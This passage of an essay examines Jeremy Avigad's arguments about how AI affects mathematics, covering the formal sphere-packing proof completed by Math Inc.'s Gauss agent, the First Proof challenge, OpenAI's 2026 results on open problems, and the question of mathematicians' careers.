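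Skuse is only partly right to place this vision close to Avigad's second path, because that path bypasses mathematics, while Yang-Hui He's oracles produce it, with formally checked proofs. Yang-Hui He also wants people to understand the results, and has proposed a "Birch Test" for discoveries by AI, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. To pass, an AI system must make the discovery without human intervention, an expert must be able to interpret the discovery, and it must matter to other researchers. A network would fail if its predictions were correct but nobody learned any mathematics from them.

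The two men differ more over who asks the questions. In the distant future Yang-Hui He describes, AI finds the problems and people explain the answers afterward. Avigad objected to a similar arrangement when he said that the checking argument puts AI at the center. This may do little harm in pure mathematics, since a theorem is true no matter who thought of it, but in a practical project such as a bridge, the choice of question largely determines who benefits.

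### Mathematicians or only mathematical language?

The bridge example shows that people need mathematical language, but hardly that they need mathematicians. The council has to understand measurements, costs and probabilities, and engineers can audit the design, but nobody needs a new theorem.

Avigad's case for the language of mathematics supports the profession only if people will keep needing new mathematical concepts and mathematicians are the ones to develop them. Avigad hints at this in the 2025 essay when he describes mathematics as something that evolved over centuries to support deliberation. Mathematicians had to invent probability, for instance, before any council could use it to compare risks. In August 2026 he argued more directly that mathematicians know how to develop abstractions and build theories, and that computer scientists and technology companies lack the expertise to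 explore new mathematical uses of AI on mathematicians' behalf. He also wrote that mathematicians really are in danger of being replaced if other disciplines stop looking to mathematics for guidance and turn to AI instead.

The mathematician Po-Shen Loh offers another way to fill the gap. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he argues that somebody must steer AI's work toward human ends and that this takes "frontier-level research skills." That is plausible for research mathematics, but a council overseeing a bridge needs much less skill. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, argues more broadly that whatever the goals of mathematics are, people cannot achieve them without ample opportunity to study and think about it. This is a better argument for teaching mathematics widely than for employing researchers.

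It is also uncertain whether people will remain the ones who invent the concepts. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes a thought experiment by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman about an oracle that can settle any statement but cannot make definitions. Mathematicians would immediately ask it a thousand questions, and they would still have definitions to invent. But Tsimerman thinks an oracle without creativity is unlikely. If AI invents good concepts too, Avigad's argument still implies that people should learn and use them, but it no longer gives a reason for people to create them.

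### What if AI becomes very reliable, or too hard to follow?

Avigad recommends auditing the bridge calculations "until AI has established a track record," which implies that the argument for checking gets weaker as the record gets longer. But when disasters are rare, a track record takes a long time to establish. If each bridge had a 1% chance of collapsing, the chance that 300 bridges would all stand is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 successes only rule out, with 95% confidence, a collapse rate above about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 successes. This calculation also assumes that the same system keeps designing similar bridges, but AI companies replace their models every few months. An audit provides evidence about the particular bridge the town is about to build.

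The deliberation argument doesn't depend on AI making mistakes, since a reliable answer doesn't help people who haven't settled on the question. A harder case is an AI system that can predict which bridge the town would choose after a year of debate. Avigad has to say that the town loses something by skipping the debate even if the prediction is right, because he considers deliberation itself part of being human. He asserts this value more than he argues for it, and somebody who only wants a good bridge can reasonably reject it. In practice, though, some towns would have to keep holding the debates to find out whether such predictions are right.

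He sees explanations that people cannot follow as a bigger problem. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. Some computations have clear steps but too many for anyone to check by hand, while large language models are opaque in a different way. A formally checked proof may meet the need for checking, but council members still cannot weigh a reason they don't understand.

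Sometimes people can find a better explanation. Adam Wagner, whose graph-building program Avigad uses as an example, described such a case at the 2023 workshop. He and Gwenaël Joret used reinforcement learning to refute a 1962 conjecture by Paul Erdős, but their counterexample was so messy that it showed only that the conjecture was false. A 1989 paper by Thomason had offered far more insight (National Academies' *Case Studies* (2023)).

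Some AI results may have no explanation on a human scale. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that a superhuman AI mathematician might find two pages enough to explain Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes more than a hundred pages in print. The two pages would presumably depend on abstractions that people don't have, so people would have to learn those abstractions or settle for a simplified account.

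Simplified accounts can still be good enough to reason with. The beam formula leaves out rust and joints, but a council can use it to see that a pier in the middle of the river, which halves the span, would reduce the sag to about an eighth. The council members would still need this simplification if a neural network could predict the sag more accurately, because their minds are as limited as before and a prediction they couldn't reason about would give them nothing to discuss. This is a reply to the argument that such simplifications only made up for people's limited minds and that neural networks have made them unnecessary.

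## Does he think AI will displace mathematicians?

Avigad thinks that AI will overtake mathematicians at proving theorems, but that the profession can survive if mathematicians change what they do. He made this forecast in his March 2026 essay, *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, after two events in the first weeks of that year.

### The sphere-packing proof

The sphere-packing problem asks how densely equal spheres can fill space. In eight dimensions, the best arrangement puts their centers at the points of the E₈ lattice. The eight coordinates of each point are either all whole numbers or all halves of odd numbers, and they add up to an even number. The points nearest the origin, such as (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), are √2 away, so spheres of radius √2/2 just touch. An eight-dimensional ball of radius r has volume π⁴r⁸/24, and the lattice has one point per unit of volume, so the spheres fill

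π⁴/24 × (√2/2)⁸ = π⁴/384,

or about 25% of the space. Maryna Viazovska proved in 2016 that no arrangement does better. Mathematicians already knew that any function meeting certain conditions sets a ceiling on the density of every packing, and she found one whose ceiling is exactly π⁴/384.

In early 2024 Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began formalizing her proof in Lean. They wrote a blueprint, a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical language, and later opened the project to volunteers. They also welcomed contributions from AI. In the fall of 2025 a startup called Math Inc. used its agent, Gauss, to fill 30 gaps in the code, and then stopped communicating. According to the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, Math Inc.'s chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan in Pittsburgh at the end of January 2026 and asked for help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan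 suggested finishing dimension 8 first, and Han told him that Gauss had already finished it.

*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gauss took five days, during which the code grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000. Gauss had worked from the team's blueprint, definitions and partial proofs, so Avigad thought it would be unfair to advertise the result as a success for AI alone. Most of the team were early in their careers. Hariharan said in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* that they had put in two years of work and had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of it. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. replied that the small company had been concentrating on its software, that the finished proof had surprised everyone there, and that in the excitement they had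 not fully considered the consequences. The two sides agreed on a joint announcement. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) says that the company "helped" to verify the result. Avigad is not a neutral witness, since he is Hariharan's PhD adviser.

He was more worried that the company would declare the project finished. Nobody had doubted the theorem, so he considered the formalization "close to worthless" unless others could build on its code. The code Gauss wrote mostly supports his view. It includes proofs of facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2, new proofs of special cases already covered in Mathlib, and single proofs hundreds of lines long, which are hard to maintain. Cutting the 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating them. But "close to worthless" is a little strong, because Gauss also proved a general result about modular forms, the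 highly symmetric functions used in Viazovska's argument. The packing theorem did not strictly need that result, but the team had planned for it.

### First Proof

On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research as a challenge called First Proof. They had answered each with a proof of about five pages but had not published the answers, so AI systems could not have seen them in training. Two commercial systems did poorly in the organizers' own trials. The organizers then gave AI developers until February 13 to try the questions, and ICARM hosted the discussion of the results.

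Avigad credited Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia with six correct answers, though experts disagree about one of them, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Accounts of OpenAI's score differ mainly because the company revised it. The Sociable reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, updated the number of probably correct answers to six, on problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. OpenAI later conceded that its answer to problem 2 was wrong, which leaves five, the figure Scientific American also gives. Avigad gives no total for OpenAI and mentions only one solution, which experts had called correct and "quite beautiful." Mathematicians worked alongside OpenAI's model during the week, so the score is not purely the model's.

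Scientific American's first report, *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, opened with the verdict that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. Less than three weeks later, Avigad wrote that "AI will soon be able to prove theorems better than we can." He was judging by the rate of improvement, since mathematicians had laughed at ChatGPT's mathematics in November 2022 and less than four years later AI could answer some research questions.

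### How the forecast turned out

Avigad set no date for his forecast, but it came true within months. On August 1, OpenAI announced ten advances by an unreleased model called Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). On October 6, the company released 372 papers on open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the papers solved their problem completely and another 27% solved special cases. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, all of them unsolved by people, and succeeded on roughly 9%.

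In early December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the best AI systems were superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. In the space of a few months, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which was resolved on November 20. Less than a year and a half earlier, AI's best-known achievement in mathematics had been winning gold medals in a contest for school students. The people who worked with AI deserve part of the credit, but the results still seem to pass any reasonable test of Avigad's forecast.

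The forecast was only about proving theorems. Nicholas Williams, a mathematician who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), pointed out that mathematicians also have to decide what the good conjectures are. But he thought the ability to solve problems no longer set mathematicians apart.

### Who pays for mathematicians?

In the March essay, Avigad asks why universities employ mathematicians. One reason is that some students enjoy mathematics enough to major in it and have parents willing to support them. He wonders what will happen to that enjoyment if doing mathematics comes to mean asking AI questions.

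Colleagues often remind Avigad that professional chess players still exist, although computers beat all of them. He finds this small comfort, because schools don't make children play chess from kindergarten to the end of high school, and few people can make a living as chess tutors. Chess shows that an activity can survive, but not that it can support a profession the size of mathematics. He says music and art may be closer comparisons, but they struggle for money too. djbinder adds another reason for doubt, which is that Go players can keep competing with one another however strong machines become, whereas a theorem stays proved once anyone has proved it.

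Avigad considers service courses a more substantial reason for mathematicians' jobs. Mathematics departments teach these courses to students of engineering, business, computer science and other fields. AI can already do the homework that mathematicians have assigned for decades. Moving the work into supervised exams would keep students from cheating but also deprive them of tools they will use in their careers. Avigad argues that engineers now need to learn to solve problems with AI, and that engineering departments will stop sending their students to courses that don't teach this.

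Avigad's argument explains how AI could put mathematicians out of work even if it had never solved an open problem. Suppose two-thirds of a mathematics department's students come from other fields, and half of those stop enrolling. The department loses a third of its students and much of its case for hiring, even though nobody has decided that mathematical research is unnecessary. Avigad gives no enrollment figures himself, and he expects demand to fall gradually at first.

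Research matters more for recruiting. Henry Bradford, another contributor to the October reactions, worried that bright young people might no longer have enough incentive to spend years learning the craft. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, fears for his own job. But in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he warns that people often confuse such fears with the question of what mathematical research is for. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but he sees no point in keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

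### Losing the experience of thinking

By August 2026, when he published *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad had shifted his emphasis. He wrote that some mathematicians worried about jobs, but those he talked to seemed more worried about losing the experience of doing mathematics. Most of them chose the subject because they enjoy thinking. They get lost in a problem in the shower or in line for coffee, and it is hard to keep struggling with a question when ChatGPT can answer it in seconds.

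He compares this to the early twentieth century, when abstract methods displaced a more concrete style based on explicit calculation. Some mathematicians never stopped resenting the change. As late as 1964, Carl Ludwig Siegel complained about an abstract number theory book by comparing its author to a pig rooting up a beautiful garden. Avigad had studied these debates for years but says he only recently appreciated how personal they were. The comparison is a better guide to the feelings involved than to the outcome, because the abstract methods still left mathematicians to do the thinking.

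Avigad still thinks the real danger is that other disciplines will turn to AI instead of mathematics. He partly anticipated this in March when he discussed service courses. A department could save those courses by teaching students to use AI, but that would not answer his August argument. He writes that mathematics will matter less if mathematicians' only advice to an engineer is to ask ChatGPT. He also rejects the idea that mathematicians are competing with AI, just as people who drive cars are not trying to outrun them.

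### "Own it"

In March, Avigad urged mathematicians to "*own*" AI instead of fighting it. He said that following the news and writing test problems for AI companies would not be enough, and that mathematicians would have to help deploy the technology and shape it to their own purposes. The sphere-packing team had already been doing much of this when Math Inc. overtook them. They had experimented with several AI systems and used AI-written code that met their standards. Their control of the blueprint and repository did not stop the company from finishing first, but it helped them secure credit and a promise to clean up the code.

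Avigad is more specific about the remedy in the August essay. He complains that the race to settle famous conjectures with language models is "sucking the air out of the room." He wants mathematicians to explore the other tools he counts as AI, such as SAT solvers and small neural networks like the one Wagner used to find counterexamples. He also wants them to develop new methods of their own.

He admits that these other applications "have had nowhere near the successes" of language models that prove theorems. He attributes this at least partly to money, because companies have spent billions of dollars on proving theorems, far more than anyone has spent on the alternatives. That is plausible, but investors also tend to fund what already works, and only serious funding for the alternatives could show how much the lack of money held them back. Language models are also beginning to do the same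 work. Of OpenAI's 372 October results, 78 were counterexamples, which Wagner's method is good at finding. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, so the alternatives are no longer obviously cheaper for a mathematician with a problem to solve.

Avigad's complaint about academic careers applies whichever tools succeed. Young mathematicians have learned to build formal libraries, train networks and translate problems for solvers, but they often have to publish this work in computer science venues. Those publications "count for nothing" in applications for mathematics jobs, so many of these mathematicians have left for AI companies. He wants departments to value such work and doctoral students to learn the basics of the tools, as they now learn basic algebra and analysis even if they never use them again.

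Others have since taken up the point about careers. The October 2026 summit report from Harvard CMSA recommends that universities change their incentives as the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work shifts, and that mathematicians get credit for taking part in large collaborations. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the report also suggests that departments might accept research statements without future plans, because research is changing so quickly.

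### Whose purposes?

Avigad calls AI "nothing more than technology, designed to serve our purposes." *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026), by the organizers of a September 2025 workshop in Leiden, gives reasons to doubt that it serves those purposes. The paper warns that new tools can change which problems mathematicians consider important, and that the discipline could lose its intellectual autonomy to commercial interests. Math Inc.'s software delivered the finished proof the company wanted, rather than the usable library the sphere-packing team wanted.

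Avigad shares some of this concern. He dislikes the prospect of mathematics depending on big technology companies and expensive subscriptions, and he says the companies are rushing to impress investors. But the Leiden organizers propose a more institutional remedy than he does. They want open-source infrastructure under academic oversight, licenses that protect formal libraries from commercial use without attribution, and a regularly updated statement of ethical principles. They also want the community to own its benchmarks, because AI developers learn from them what mathematicians value.

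OpenAI's October release made the problem more concrete. In the Proofs and Prompts collection, Henry Wilton described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries and that gave them long-term goals and a measure of progress. He objected that OpenAI had published hundreds of solutions at once without naming authors or submitting them to journals. Mathematicians who become expert users of such a system would still have no say in which problems it is used on next.

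The number theorist Akshay Venkatesh helped organize the Leiden workshop, and he and Avigad have commented on each other's essays. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh is more concerned with how people think than with tools. He compares his own solution of an Olympiad problem with one by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. The problem asks for all positive whole numbers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same once n is large enough, and the only solution is a = b = 1.

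AlphaProof looked at remainders after division by ab + 1. For a = 2 and b = 3, that means dividing by 7. When n = 5, the two numbers are 35 and 245, both multiples of 7. When n = 6, they are 67 and 731, and neither is a multiple of 7. The remainders of powers of 2 and 3 repeat every six steps, so the same change occurs between 11 and 12, between 17 and 18, and so on, and the greatest common divisor never becomes constant.

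Venkatesh instead considers one prime at a time. If ab + 1 were 15, he would work with 3 and 5 separately. With a prime, he can divide remainders much as he would divide ordinary numbers, using habits he learned at school. AlphaProof has different limits on memory and time, so it doesn't particularly need this shortcut. Venkatesh concludes that mathematicians' concepts are partly adaptations to the human mind. Because machines also save people mental effort, some of these concepts may fall out of use, and mathematicians in the near future might find today's mathematics almost unintelligible.

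Venkatesh, like Avigad, thinks mathematics will survive only if it stays useful to people outside the field. Avigad wants mathematicians to offer outsiders new methods, while Venkatesh wants them to make communication central to the subject and to talk seriously with scholars in the sciences, humanities and arts. An engineer who needs a faster solver would get more from Avigad's proposal. Venkatesh's is better suited to mathematics that has no application yet, because mathematicians can still explain its ideas.

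AI is already doing some of the explaining, though. One of OpenAI's October papers ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behavior of prime numbers, and mathematicians then competed to find simpler proofs. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant one in conversation with Astra and wrote that "no human originality is claimed." Bryce Kerr, who found another, told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks AI for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wants human understanding to remain central, but notes that some people may be happy to leave understanding to AI as well.

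### What if AI builds the tools too?

In proposing his remedy, Avigad assumes that if mathematicians don't develop new ways of using AI in mathematics, nobody will. He considers whether computer scientists and technology companies could do it, but not whether AI could.

The sphere-packing work shows how quickly the need for human preparation can shrink. In dimension 8, Gauss started from nearly two years of work by the team. For dimension 24, Poiroux said, the company gave Gauss only the published paper, and it produced about 120,000 lines of Lean. People had discovered the proof, and the result builds on the one in dimension 8, but nobody had to write a new blueprint.

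If AI can also translate problems for solvers and design neural networks, the technical skills Avigad wants departments to reward will become less scarce. That weakens his case for training mathematicians to build tools. But such AI could also ease the crowding out, because a mathematician could ask a language model to set up a search like Wagner's instead of spending years learning how. More people might then try the methods he thinks the profession neglects.

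Mathematicians would still have to decide what to look for and which results were worth keeping. The sphere-packing team had that authority over its own repository, and Math Inc. agreed to meet its standards. But the company could have announced the proof alone and moved on, so the Leiden organizers' case for independent infrastructure is stronger if AI builds the tools.

None of this guarantees that mathematicians will keep their jobs. Avigad himself says that universities employ mathematicians largely because students in other fields need to learn mathematics. An AI system good enough to build the new tools might also be good enough to teach engineers to use them.
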